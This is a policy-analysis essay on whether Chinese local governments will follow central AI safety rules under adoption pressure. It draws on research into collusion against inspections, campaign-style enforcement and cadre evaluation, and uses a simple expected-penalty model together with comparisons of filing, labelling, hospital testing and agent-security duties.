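Rewards matter less if someone reliably checks the work, but the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, who did fieldwork in a township in north China, doubted that anyone reliably does. *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (Zhou 2010) describes how local governments join with their immediate superiors to deal with inspections from higher up.

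A township official told Zhou that before a provincial team came to check on birth control, the city warned its subordinates to make sure no problems arose. Once the team reached the county, officials phoned ahead with its route and licence plate numbers. Village cadres watched the main roads from early morning, and when they saw the team coming, villagers took away the babies born in violation of the rules. Zhou also cites a township that closed its unsafe small coal mines on the orders of national safety inspectors. The mines reopened the day after the inspectors left, and officials up to the city level denied it.

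Superiors help conceal failures partly because they share the punishment. Under joint responsibility, a serious failure in a township also counts against the county officials who supervise it. These officials also know inspections from both sides, since a county family planning bureau might host provincial inspectors one day and inspect its own townships the next. And because most officials at county level or below spend their whole careers in the same county, someone who refuses to cooperate has nowhere else to go.

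Zhou concluded that collusion is unlikely to fail and has minor consequences when it does. Harsher incentives can make it worse, especially when targets are unrealistic or hard to verify. One city official complained that superiors sometimes ask for the moon within three days. Officials who can't meet such demands will submit paperwork instead.

For AI, the equivalent of moving the babies is probably producing a test report after the fact. Suppose a city's health bureau launches a chatbot without a security test, and the province then announces an inspection. The city's leaders have already listed the chatbot among the year's achievements, and the city's cyberspace office never objected to it. The leaders and the office would both rather help the bureau find a contractor to produce the missing report than tell the province that no test was done.

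Enforcement figures can also be misleading. Another township official told Zhou that finding no birth control violations would be a problem, because fines paid the wages of about twenty temporary staff. The township found two or three violations a year, which brought in 200,000 to 300,000 yuan. A steady number of punished violations is therefore weak evidence that a rule works, and so is the fact that local cyberspace offices dealt with thousands of AI products in 2026.

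Zhou also saw benefits in collusion. A uniform national rule suits some places badly, and bending it can be the only way to do useful work there. A county whose chatbot only gives out office opening hours may do no harm by skipping a full security test. But Zhou doubted that any system could allow helpful flexibility while eliminating the harmful kind, because officials who learn to bend the rules in one case will expect to do the same in others.

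In a reply, *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, O'Brien (2010) argued that Beijing surely knows all this and expects officials to carry out only part of what it orders. On this account, periodic crackdowns are meant to limit collusion, and ending collusion may not even be desirable. If O'Brien is right, many safety requirements could be ignored for years without the centre treating this as a crisis.

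### When skipping pays

The whole argument reduces to one inequality. An official skips a safety step when:

*G* > *p* × *L*

*G* is the career gain from faster adoption, *p* is the chance of being caught while still in post, and *L* is the penalty. In an invented example, a health bureau's director gains 4 points by launching a chatbot before the year-end evaluation and loses 40 if caught without a security test. Skipping the test benefits the director if *p* is below *G* ÷ *L*, which here is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1. If *p* is 0.05, the expected penalty is 2 points, so the director gains by skipping the test. If *p* is 0.2, the expected penalty is 8 points and the director runs the test.

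A short posting lowers *p*, because faults take time to surface. Suppose an untested chatbot has a 5% chance each year of causing a leak that reveals the test was skipped. The chance of exposure within *T* years is 1 − 0.95^*T*, which is 5% for one year, just under 10% for two and about 14% for three. With the same chatbot and the same penalty, a director who expects to move on within two years therefore skips the test, while one who expects to stay for three years runs it.

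The effect disappears if superiors reliably punish officials after they move. Some evidence suggests that tenure matters in practice. Drawing on fieldwork between 2010 and 2012, Eaton and Kostka (2014) argued in *Authoritarian environmentalism undermined?* that frequent moves by local leaders may hinder green policies, though rotation also seems to help by easing coordination. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement*, a statistical analysis of environmental enforcement in 2014–2016, similarly found that campaigns can work better where officials have longer tenure.

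*G* also varies over time. *Rethinking Local Governance and Accountability* argues that local leaders prioritize different policies at different points in their tenure to improve their chances of promotion. A launch is probably worth most shortly before a reshuffle, when the director also has the least time left to be caught.

A veto target raises *L*. If a missing test cancels all the director's other achievements for the year, the penalty might rise from 40 points to 120. The threshold would then fall to about 0.03, so even a director with a 5% chance of being caught would run the test.

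Collusion can undo this. Suppose city officials have a 25% chance of discovering the missing test and, if they do, an 80% chance of reporting it to the province, so that *p* is 0.2. The province then makes testing a veto target and holds the city's leaders jointly responsible. Because they now have much more to lose, the chance that they report the problem drops to 10%.

| Situation | *G* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Director's choice |
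|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, little chance of being caught | 4 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | Skip |
| Ordinary penalty, city usually reports | 4 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Test |
| Veto target, little chance of being caught | 4 | 0.05 | 120 | 6 | Test |
| Veto target, city rarely reports | 4 | 0.025 | 120 | 3 | Skip |

A director who used to run the test now skips it, although the penalty has tripled. This is a numerical example of Zhou's point about harsh incentives. A tougher penalty helps only if someone who would not be blamed for the fault can find it.

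Compliance on paper also lowers *p*. A contractor's invented report costs little, delays nothing and satisfies an inspector who checks only documents, so a director who wouldn't dare go without a report may be willing to use a false one.

The inequality leaves out any concern the director has for patients, and officials with a conscience will often run the test even when skipping it would serve their interests better. It also treats *G*, *p* and *L* as known, when a real official can only guess them. Even so, it shows what evidence would settle the matter. The later section on officials' evaluations estimates *G*, and the section on pollution control estimates *p* and *L*. The result can then be checked against what officials did with DeepSeek and OpenClaw.

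### Fear of blame

One objection is that local officials are too cautious to put adoption targets ahead of safety requirements. An official gets little more than a line in an annual report for a successful chatbot, but could lose his career over a leak of hospital records. Officials who fear blame more than they value credit would test every system before launching it, or avoid launching any.

The inequality can account for such an official. If the director dreads blame so much that a 40-point penalty feels like 100, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and a 5% chance of being caught is enough to make testing worthwhile. But the director can also be blamed for falling behind. If missing the adoption target would lose the director a further 6 points, skipping the test is worth 10, and the threshold returns to 0.1. The blame for lagging is also more certain, since the rankings come out every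 year and the leak may never happen. The State Council's call for "fault tolerance" would also reduce the penalty for failure.

Fear doesn't always produce compliance, either. Family planning was a veto target, so officials had good reason to fear missing it, and some responded by hiding births. A health director who is just as afraid of failing might order more test reports without making the AI system any safer.

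The objection is strongest for harms that people outside government notice. Patients who find their records online will complain, and no superior can easily hide that. Caution should therefore do more to prevent public leaks than slower harms, such as a model wrongly ranking some families lower for housing aid, because those families may never learn that a model was involved.

### Old theories, new policy

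The other objection is that these theories describe a China that has changed and rest on narrow evidence. Lieberthal admitted in the 1992 volume that the evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, only one of the six groups of bureaucracies he listed. Foreign scholars had met few officials above vice-minister and had almost no access to the security services or local Party secretaries. Bargaining may have looked so common because the disputes they studied were about money and projects. The theory therefore fits AI Plus, which the NDRC coordinates, better than it fits the CAC's content rules, which are closer to the propaganda system's work.

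Beijing has also taken back much of the money and authority it gave away in the 1980s. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) uses the drive to merge military and civilian technology to examine how far policy-making under Xi has departed from the theory.

Zhou argues that centralisation makes collusion more likely. A more uniform policy passed down a longer chain of command fits local conditions less well, so superiors have to allow more adaptation. Zhou restated the argument in a 2022 book, and China Leadership Monitor's *Interview with Xueguang Zhou* (2020) calls it a paradox that the centre holds nearly all power while local governments keep enormous discretion. A scholar in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (June 2026) still described the system as one of "centralized authority but decentralized implementation". These statements show that specialists still find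 the idea useful, but they aren't new tests of it.

The biggest difference may be how Beijing can check compliance. An inspector looking for unregistered babies had to travel to the village, where residents could see the inspector coming. A CAC inspector can question a public chatbot from an office in Beijing without telling anyone, which makes *p* higher and collusion harder. Companies that offer AI to the public therefore have good reason to worry. But inspectors can't remotely test a staff assistant on a hospital's internal network, and still have to ask the local government for access.

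## The view that central safety rules hold

Scholars who expect Beijing's rules to survive cite some of the same evidence as those who expect them to fail, such as the rural officials who enforced birth limits but ignored the ban on excessive charges. Edin concluded that the Party is "selectively effective" because it controls its local agents well but uses that control for only a few purposes. On this view, an AI safety requirement will hold if the centre ranks it above adoption, even where mayors are eager to adopt AI.

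### How the Party enforces its priorities

In the townships Edin studied, the government head signed the contract for industry, but in one township the Party secretary, who was more senior, signed the 20-page contract for public order. Superiors also added targets when a problem became urgent. One Zhejiang county began scoring its townships on complaint letters in 1999 because higher-level officials had started to worry about them. In principle, a county could add AI incidents to next year's contracts just as quickly.

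Superiors had tools besides scores. In one Jiangsu county, the Party secretary of the top-ranked township also served as a deputy secretary of the county, which rewarded the official and gave the county better information about its most successful township. Counties also rotated township leaders and put outsiders in charge of successful townships more often than weak ones. In one Zhejiang county with 12 townships, only one Party secretary and none of the township heads came from the township they ran.

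This partly answers Zhou's argument about collusion. An outsider who hopes for a county post has less reason to protect a township's secrets, although the county may still hide things from the province. If superiors treat AI as they treated rural industry, they will watch the leading AI districts most closely, and a poorer county that copies those districts will get less attention.

Edin also argued that cadre evaluation can't handle more than a few goals at once, especially when they conflict. Beijing seemed sincere about cutting the taxes and fees that farmers paid, but it wanted growth more, and local officials needed the money to meet their other targets.

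Whenever a rule fails, a defender of the theory can therefore reply that Beijing never ranked it very high. A fair test has to judge a rule's ranking before looking at whether the rule held. Useful signs include a veto target, a senior official who answers for the result, and economic costs that Beijing has already accepted. Political content rules do well on this test, and most other AI safety rules do less well.

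### Tighter control under Xi

Edin did her fieldwork in the 1990s, and the centre has since tightened its control over local governments. Xi has introduced new ways to monitor and punish them and sent thousands of local officials to prison, according to Kostka and Nahm in *Central–Local Relations*. In the inequality, these changes raise *L*, the penalty for disobedience, and probably *p*, the chance of being caught.

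Beijing also has more financial influence. Kostka and Nahm draw on a study of Hebei province, where the centre tied funding to its air pollution plan. This worked because local governments there were short of money. The townships Edin studied had their own business income and would have felt less of this pressure. Beijing could likewise make AI funding depend on a security test.

Research on environmental policy also supports the general argument. *Curbing elite capture or enhancing resources* (2024) found that recentralised pollution enforcement worked better because it curbed local protectionism. Beijing has also kept control where it delegates. According to *Selective decentralization under the trend of centralization reforms*, localities gained the power to write their own environmental laws on condition that these didn't contradict national ones. Much the same condition applies to the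 draft AI regulations in Xiamen and Hangzhou.

But Kostka and Nahm don't think central control is enough. Even where Beijing supervised state-owned companies directly, central officials quietly tolerated their pollution for the sake of economic results. The centre isn't always the more safety-minded side. The NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus, is mainly concerned with growth. Kostka and Nahm also compare the Chinese state to a dinosaur with a tiny brain and a big body, because the centre has few staff for the amount it has to check.

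Research has found that local governments sometimes comply eagerly without much pressure. In wind and solar power, they carried out vague central mandates that had no specific enforcement, because the industries also brought growth. CAC filing is somewhat similar, since a district that wants AI companies also wants their products on the market legally.

### The precedent of content control

Political censorship of the internet is the best evidence that a central rule can survive local enthusiasm for a technology. Chinese cities competed for internet companies for decades, and more than a billion people came online. Beijing has blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009, and no mainland city has lifted the blocks for its residents, although a more open internet might have attracted foreign investors. Some people get around the blocks, and censors miss some material.

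One reason is that local leaders want to prevent unrest too. Public order has long been a veto target, so a post that brings people onto the streets threatens the mayor as well as Beijing. Companies also do most of the censorship. A platform hires its own censors and risks its business if they fail, so a mayor's career gain from helping it skip the rules, *G*, is close to zero.

Beijing also has direct influence over the companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe a CAC-controlled investment fund that has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such "golden shares", often only 1% of the equity, can carry a veto over investments or the choice of executives. District leaders who want to please a company can't waive that veto.

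Chinese generative AI developed under this system. The CAC's filing procedure uses the same basic method, so content regulation is a strong precedent for public AI services.

Blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, is a second precedent. All of China's provincial governments had issued policies on it by 2022, and the planning commission saw it as a source of growth. But the CAC stressed its risks and used censorship, monitoring and campaign-style penalties. In 2017 the central bank and six ministries halted banking transactions and fundraising in cryptocurrency.

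Hai and Klingler-Vidra (2022), in *Chinese blockchain*, examined what was left of the industry in May 2022 by analysing how 197 start-ups in the business database Crunchbase described their products and customers. Beijing had 110 of them, Shanghai 53 and Shenzhen only 34, despite Shenzhen's strength in technology. The Beijing companies mostly built infrastructure for government customers, while many in Shenzhen had bet on cryptocurrency. Some entrepreneurs had moved abroad, including the entire Shenzhen team behind a cryptocurrency mining service in Quebec. Hai and Klingler-Vidra concluded that the three cities were converging on Beijing's model, which they regretted because they thought it left less room for innovation.

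However, data from a single year can't show convergence. The cities still differed in 2022, when Shanghai's companies served private finance and Shenzhen's still worked on cryptocurrency. Beijing may also have had more start-ups for reasons unrelated to regulation. The ban and the departures are better evidence because they show that the central government was willing to damage an industry that a rich city was good at.

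A ban is also easier to enforce than a safety test. An inspector can see whether a cryptocurrency exchange is open, but can't tell from outside whether a hospital tested its chatbot properly.

### What Beijing is telling officials now

The current official case for central control begins with a warning from the NDRC. On 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published its AI Plus opinion, Zhang Kailin of the commission's high-tech department told regions to avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion". Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reports that the commission wanted each region to build on its own strengths.

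The same press conference gave local officials reasons to hurry. Zhang also promised more investment in major AI projects, according to *AI set for greater policy support* (Tan and Ouyang, 2025). The NDRC planned to keep issuing vouchers for computing power and to test consumer subsidies for AI products. Huo Fupeng, who runs one of the commission's research centres, called the next one to two years a "critical window" and urged a mobilisation of resources across society, according to *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (Xinhua, 2025). Zhang's warning did not address testing, and a mayor could reasonably conclude that the commission wanted fast adoption without duplicated data centres.

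On 9 October 2026, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a weightier document, *关于发展新质生产力的意见*. Its opinions concern "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Because the document also comes from the Party leadership, local officials can't easily treat it as a matter for the government alone.

The tenth paragraph orders the full implementation of AI Plus, including a faster rollout of AI phones, connected cars and humanoid robots. It ends with an order to build a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In the State Council's 2025 opinion, that phrase appeared in a passage on global cooperation. Here it is part of the instructions for domestic adoption, so an official in charge of AI Plus can't easily treat safety as another department's responsibility.

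Still, the safety sentence has no number, deadline or named agency. The coordinators are the Party's central economic office and the NDRC, and the opinions give the CAC no specific role. The fifteenth paragraph calls for stronger governance of AI but also for fewer on-site inspections and more supervision through data. This approach suits public chatbots better than a hospital's internal assistant.

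In the closing part, the leadership promises to hold people responsible for major losses from herd-like rushes, blind investment "and the like" (等). This is the threat that defenders of central control would most like to cite, but it does not explicitly mention AI risks. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) puts bubbles and AI risks in one headline, which could give the impression that the threat covers both. "And the like" might still cover large financial losses from an AI failure, in which case a city's leaders could be held responsible.

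The NDRC's explanation, however, focused on money. In an interview with Xinhua on the day of publication, an NDRC official condemned predatory bidding for companies, copycat projects and wasteful spending. On safety, the official called for foresight about ethics, data security and industrial risks, and for better laws and review rules, but mentioned no punishment. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, the commission also wanted local governments to use the 2026 campaign on how officials view performance to avoid rushing into identical projects.

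The clause would therefore do little to deter the health bureau director in the earlier example. A chatbot that costs a few hundred thousand yuan can hardly cause a major investment loss, so the new threat does not change *L*.

A campaign against waste could help indirectly. If it makes superiors suspicious of rushed launches, *G* will fall and the director may run the test. But it could also steer officials towards cheap, lightly regulated tools such as free open-source agents.

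There is already some evidence of how central guidance changes as it passes to local governments. At a briefing on 20 October 2026, the NDRC said it would make provincial planners control the plans of cities and counties. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, cited a study by its own research institute that illustrates the concern. Of 291 published five-year plans from cities, 257 listed the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis as a future industry, up from 23 in the previous round.

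This fits Edin's argument well, because a signal about what Beijing favours reached almost 90% of the cities studied. But cities were less responsive to the commission's advice to suit local conditions. Officials could likewise give AI safety less weight if they treat it as a qualification to the order to adopt AI.

### Local governments as partners

Cheng and Lim doubt that central and local governments are opponents. They describe a collaboration in which Beijing sets goals, local governments pay companies to pursue them, and companies help write the rules. The state can influence companies without owning them. Of the 15 companies that Beijing has named as AI national champions, ten have no state shareholders, and the average state stake is about 6%. If they are right, much of the obedience to Beijing comes from subsidies and career incentives, and less of it depends on punishment.

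The best evidence for this view comes from government contracts. When Yitu sold facial recognition to railway police in Nanjing, it had to hand over the custom source code, return all data and delete its own copies. Huawei's 2024 cloud services contract with the Sichuan provincial government has stricter terms. If Huawei fails to meet its data security duties, including destroying all copies of the data when the contract ends, it owes 30% of the contract's value. If it fails to report a major security incident promptly, it must refund the full contract value and pay a further 20%.

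Local offices wrote these terms into their own purchases, so the central government's concern with data security clearly reached them. The terms also place little burden on officials, since the company bears the risk, and they protect the government's data. Two contracts are not evidence that anyone checked whether the companies deleted the data, and Cheng and Lim accept that informal data sharing may exist.

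The evidence on regulation is less reassuring. Local officials compete for AI companies and often lack technical expertise, so they may delay or relax compliance. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless commercial taxis on public roads in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for such cars. By 2024, Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city. One collided with a pedestrian that year, which prompted new scrutiny of their safety.

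Shaanxi province let the retailer JD.com test drone deliveries in 2017, and in 2018 the national aviation regulator chose the company to lead an official pilot there. In Shenzhen, Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021 and received the regulator's formal approval in 2023.

Cheng and Lim see mutual accommodation in these cases, but someone who expects local pressure to win could cite the same facts, because deployment came first and national approval or rules came later. Beijing probably could have stopped the taxis and drones, as it stopped cryptocurrency trading, but it chose not to. That supports the claim that the centre is in control, but it also means that central control offers little protection when Beijing is as keen on a technology as the city is.

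### From censorship to technical safety

The main objection to this view is that success in censorship may not carry over to technical safety. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's censorship by asking it a forbidden question, but a flaw that lets strangers reach patient records can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Kostka and Nahm report a similar divide in Hebei, where the central government closely directed work on air pollution, which everyone could see, and left localities far more freedom over soil and water.

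Local motives differ too, since a security test may delay an announcement the mayor wants to make. A city that builds its own AI system would also have to enforce technical rules against itself.

Another problem is how to define success. Companies know what score they need in the content tests for filing, but no comparable pass mark exists for whether an agent will stay under human control, so even a determined central government has no such standard to enforce.

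Defenders of this view have a reasonable reply on ordinary security. Testers already know how to look for exposed records and weak passwords, and the CAC could require these tests before it approves a public service, using the procedure that already works for content. Companies would have to comply or stay off the market. The Huawei contract suggests that local governments will also accept technical duties when a supplier carries them out.

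The argument that central rules hold is much weaker for a tool that a county office installs for its own staff. No company needs a licence for it, and nobody outside the office can test it from Beijing by asking it questions. To protect the people whose records the tool reads, the central government would have to make testing mandatory rather than advisory, tie it to the careers of the officials responsible, and find inspectors who don't depend on those officials.

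## The view that it depends on the rule and on the moment

Beijing shut down cryptocurrency trading but tolerated Wuhan's driverless taxis. Some scholars try to explain this mixture rather than ask whether the centre or the localities are stronger in general. One explanation is that some rules are much easier to enforce than others. Another is that the centre tolerates local experiments for a while and then tightens control. Both can be true. If the rule matters most, Beijing could protect a safety requirement by rewriting it to make it easier to enforce, but if the moment matters most, a neglected requirement may go unenforced until there is a scandal.

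### What makes a rule hold

Three features of a rule seem to matter. A rule is easy to observe if someone outside the local government can check compliance without that government's help. It carries blame if a failure can be traced to a particular official or company. It has one owner if a single body can stop a launch and must answer for the consequences. In the inequality, easy observation raises *p* and blame raises *L*. Shared ownership lowers *p*, because an office that shares a duty with three others can assume one of them did the check.

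*Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann 2008) found a similar divide in economic reform. Local experiments worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from new kinds of business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which need active public supervision and strict central enforcement. A security test on a clinic's internal software is a social good of this kind, because patients benefit from it but can't see whether anyone ran it.

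The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, described in Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), offer a cleaner comparison. The rules pushed platforms to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations, and platforms added the feature. The rules also told companies to "actively transmit positive energy", but this was too vague to enforce. The regulator, the companies and the period were the same, so differences in Beijing's power can't explain the different results.

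### Four duties compared

The duty to file a chatbot has all three features. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tells app operators to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so any customer can look for them. The CAC makes the final decision, and a company that launches without filing takes the blame.

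Companies do file their generative AI services with the CAC, which recorded 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The total reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026. Shanghai, like Beijing, publicises its count, which was 211 in August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

App registration, which local offices handle alone, is growing faster than filing. At the end of June there were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Over the next four months filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%. Companies may be building apps faster than models, but one would also expect the checks on registration to be looser.

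A missing label on synthetic content is harder to spot than a missing filing number, because an inspector first has to know that AI made the content. Responsibility is also spread out. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a liable party at every layer of the supply chain, down to the users. But a few large platforms carry much of the content, and regulators know which ones they are.

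Regulators have enforced the labelling rule against both accounts and platforms. In February, TechNode (2026) reported that a campaign had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In April, regulators punished three platforms with inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). These penalties are mild for a platform. But a missing label does little to help a mayor meet an adoption target, so local officials have little reason to protect offenders. Large platforms will probably label most of what they can detect, and small accounts will keep evading the rule.

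If nobody tests a hospital's diagnostic model, a wrong diagnosis doesn't reveal the lack of testing, because doctors also make mistakes without AI. The doctor who signed the diagnosis may get the blame. The hospital, its supplier, the health authorities and the medical device regulator all have some responsibility for testing the model.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* reviewed how China's top 100 hospitals used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and examined 58 deployed models. Hospitals clearly reported an assessment before deployment for only 21 of them, gave the results for 13, and identified risks and countermeasures for five. Some hospitals may have run tests without publicising them, so these figures are a lower bound. But these are leading hospitals, and county hospitals probably have fewer people who could run such tests.

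The rules also depend on who builds the system. For several years China has had guidelines for reviewing and registering AI medical devices, which mainly affect companies that want to sell them. When hospitals began installing DeepSeek themselves, the specific response was an "expert consensus" in March 2025. According to *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a committee of the Beijing Health Law Society and a group of legal and ethics experts from a biomedical engineering society wrote it. Neither body can shut a system down. If a rule's features decide whether it survives local adoption targets, commercial diagnostic products will be properly tested more often than general models that hospitals have adapted for the same purpose.

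**Securing an AI agent on an office network.** A badly secured agent works as well as a secure one until someone attacks it. After a leak, investigators may struggle to tell whether a wrong setting, a malicious web page or a careless employee caused it. The office, its contractor, the police and the cyberspace office share responsibility for securing the agent. Nobody has to approve its installation.

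The rule-based account therefore predicts widespread neglect, at least until a superior becomes worried. The superior's easiest response is then to ban the agent, because checking that an agent has the right permissions takes skill, while anyone can count the computers that still have it installed. The likely outcome is a blanket shutdown, in which an office stops a whole class of activity, compliant or not, to satisfy an order. That would prevent some leaks, but it would also remove safe and useful agents, and staff might start using them on their own phones.

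### Experiments and campaigns

On the account based on timing, Beijing often wants localities to run ahead of the rules. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) studied the reorganisation of state companies after 1978, in which repeated local experiments helped reformers get round powerful vested interests and ideological opposition. The title refers to a process that encourages local initiative but leaves ultimate control with the central government. On this account, a city that launches an AI service before the rules are ready may be doing what Beijing hopes some cities will do.

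Testing policies locally works best when mistakes are small and reversible. A city can't recall leaked medical records the way it can cancel a bad subsidy. Beijing may also learn the wrong lesson from pilots, because they tend to take place in richer areas where leaders make an extra effort to succeed. A poorer county that copies a pilot may have neither the money nor the staff to do it safely.

Experiments explain the tolerant phase. Zhou, whose work on collusion supports the view that local pressure wins, explains the strict phase in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*. Zhou argues that the state alternates between bureaucratic routine and campaigns, which suspend routine to force officials to act. Routine fails because the country is huge, the chain of command is long and officials filter what their superiors hear. Officials also depend more on their superiors'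 judgment than on formal rules, which makes them cautious in ordinary times but overzealous once a superior's wishes are clear.

Zhou's main example dates from 1768, when rumours of sorcerers who stole people's souls spread across China. Local officials correctly judged the early cases to be isolated. The emperor believed the rumours disguised a rebellion and that officials were covering it up, so he launched a campaign and severely punished those he accused of evading their duty. Officials then set aside their own judgment and hunted for plotters. After eight months it was clear there was no rebellion. The emperor ended the campaign and punished some senior officials as scapegoats. A campaign can therefore overcome local resistance even when local officials are right.

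The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij found a similar pattern in modern regulation. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes long periods of few inspections, weak sanctions and strong influence by regulated firms, followed by short periods of intense inspection and tough penalties. Central authorities monitor local enforcers more closely during the strict periods. Campaigns pursue prominent targets, sometimes after a scandal. Western governments run enforcement campaigns too.

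*Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* describes local governments that closed polluting sites as instructed during campaigns and then took the blame for acting indiscriminately. An official who has been through this may enforce the next campaign less eagerly.

The inequality shows why the timing of a campaign matters. Take the health bureau director from the earlier example, who gains 4 points by skipping a test and loses 40 if caught. Suppose campaigns fill four months of the year, and the chance of being caught is 0.3 for a launch during a campaign and 0.05 otherwise. A director who can't predict the campaigns faces an average chance of about 0.13 and an expected penalty of 5.3 points, so the director runs the test. But if the campaign comes at the same time every year, the director can skip the test and launch in another month, when the expected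 penalty is 2 points.

The CAC's AI campaigns have been fairly predictable so far. The 2025 campaign began in late April, and its targets included unregistered AI services (China Media Project). Its first phase dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content (MLex, *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, 2025). The 2026 campaign, which also targeted missing filings, began on 30 April and was planned to last four months (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). Its first phase dealt with four times as many products as the first phase in 2025 and removed more than 6 million pieces of content (Legal Daily, *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个*, 2026).

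Violations may have returned after the first campaign, or many new products may simply have appeared. A campaign repeated every spring is also close to becoming routine.

The campaigns have mostly pursued visible problems. The second phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with about 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC published seven groups of example cases, including fake disaster footage, impersonated celebrities and violent cartoons for children, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). None concerned an insecure system or a missing test. The type of rule therefore seems to matter even during a crackdown, and a hospital's internal model can go unnoticed.

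### Loose and tight periods

Singer and Sheehan argue that timing matters in national AI policy because Chinese leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. How strong they feel depends on the state of the economy and on how they see China's technological position.

| Period | Economy | Perceived position in AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
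| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Few rules, heavy investment |
| 2020 to late 2022 | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | New CAC rules, crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Behind, after the launch of ChatGPT | Softer rules, larger role for the NDRC |
| From early 2025 | Weak | Strong, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Unsettled |

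The generative AI measures are this view's best example of loosening. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that companies ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. The NDRC was the second of its seven signatories, after the CAC.

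Singer and Sheehan say the two drivers moved together until 2025, when China became more confident about AI while its economy stayed weak. But their first period doesn't quite fit, because growth was solid while China still thought it was behind. The drivers were already pushing policy in different directions, and policy was loose. That suggests technological confidence matters more than growth. If so, policy should have tightened after DeepSeek's success.

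Events since then partly bear this out. The labelling rules, the limits on humanlike services and the larger campaign of 2026 all came while China felt confident. But in the same period the State Council set its adoption targets, and safety guidance for local governments remained advisory. Control over content has tightened, while control over much of what officials install for themselves has loosened or never begun. Differences between rules can explain that split, which a single national cycle can't.

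The evidence for the cycle is also thin. Four periods give only three turning points, and nobody can measure the leaders' confidence directly. Filing stayed compulsory even in the loose period of 2023 and 2024. Most of the swings were in rules for companies, so they are weak evidence of whether a county would test its own systems in a strict year.

### What each view predicts

The three views differ on four points that later evidence can test. The AI waves in the table are the rush to install DeepSeek's models in 2025 and the spread of the agent OpenClaw in 2026.

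| | Local pressure wins | Central rules hold | It depends on the rule and the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in officials' evaluations | Many points for adoption, few for safety | Heavy weight or a veto for safety duties that Beijing ranks high | Points for safety duties that superiors can count, such as incidents |
| Detection of skipped steps | Rare, because local superiors help to hide them | Common, through central inspection | Common for public services, rare for internal tools, higher during campaigns |
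| Timing of correction | After serious harm, or never | Before harm spreads | After a scandal, or when leaders feel strong |
| Behaviour in the AI waves | Offices launch first and ignore warnings | Offices slow down or stop after a warning | Public services comply, while internal tools go untested until a warning prompts bans |

The view that local pressure wins would be weakened if cities often delayed or cancelled their own AI systems because of failed tests, without a leak, inspection or campaign pushing them to. This evidence would be strongest in 2027, when the national adoption target falls due. The view that central rules hold would be weakened if most offices still skipped testing after Beijing had made it compulsory, added it to evaluations as a veto target and sent its own inspectors.

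The third view is too easy to defend, because its defenders can call a rule observable if it holds and blame the timing if it fails. To avoid this, they have to classify the rules before they look at the results. Of the four duties above, filing should hold best, followed by labelling and then hospital testing, with agent security the weakest outside a campaign. If hospitals test their own diagnostic models as reliably as companies file their chatbots, the view's claim about rules is wrong.

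To be testable, the claim about timing needs a trigger and a deadline. A reasonable version is that Beijing should launch a campaign or issue a new binding rule within a year of a widely reported leak from a government AI system. This claim would also be wrong if Beijing did neither after such a leak, or if it imposed strict tests on internal systems without a scandal and while its leaders felt weak.

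## Do adoption numbers outweigh safety in officials' evaluations?

If local pressure overrides Beijing's safety rules, it probably does so mainly through officials' evaluations, which would give many points for adopting AI and few for making it safe. Chongqing is a good place to check because it published two AI plans within eight months, and People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, has described how the city scores its officials. Governments publish plans but rarely scoring sheets, so it is much easier to learn what Chongqing's leaders want than how officials are rewarded for carrying it out.

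### Chongqing's two plans

Chongqing's December 2025 action plan aimed for more than 70% adoption by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027. The State Council's target is 70% by 2027, so Chongqing gave itself about 12 months to reach that level, while the country as a whole had about 24. A three-month security test would take a quarter of the city's time, compared with an eighth of the national schedule.

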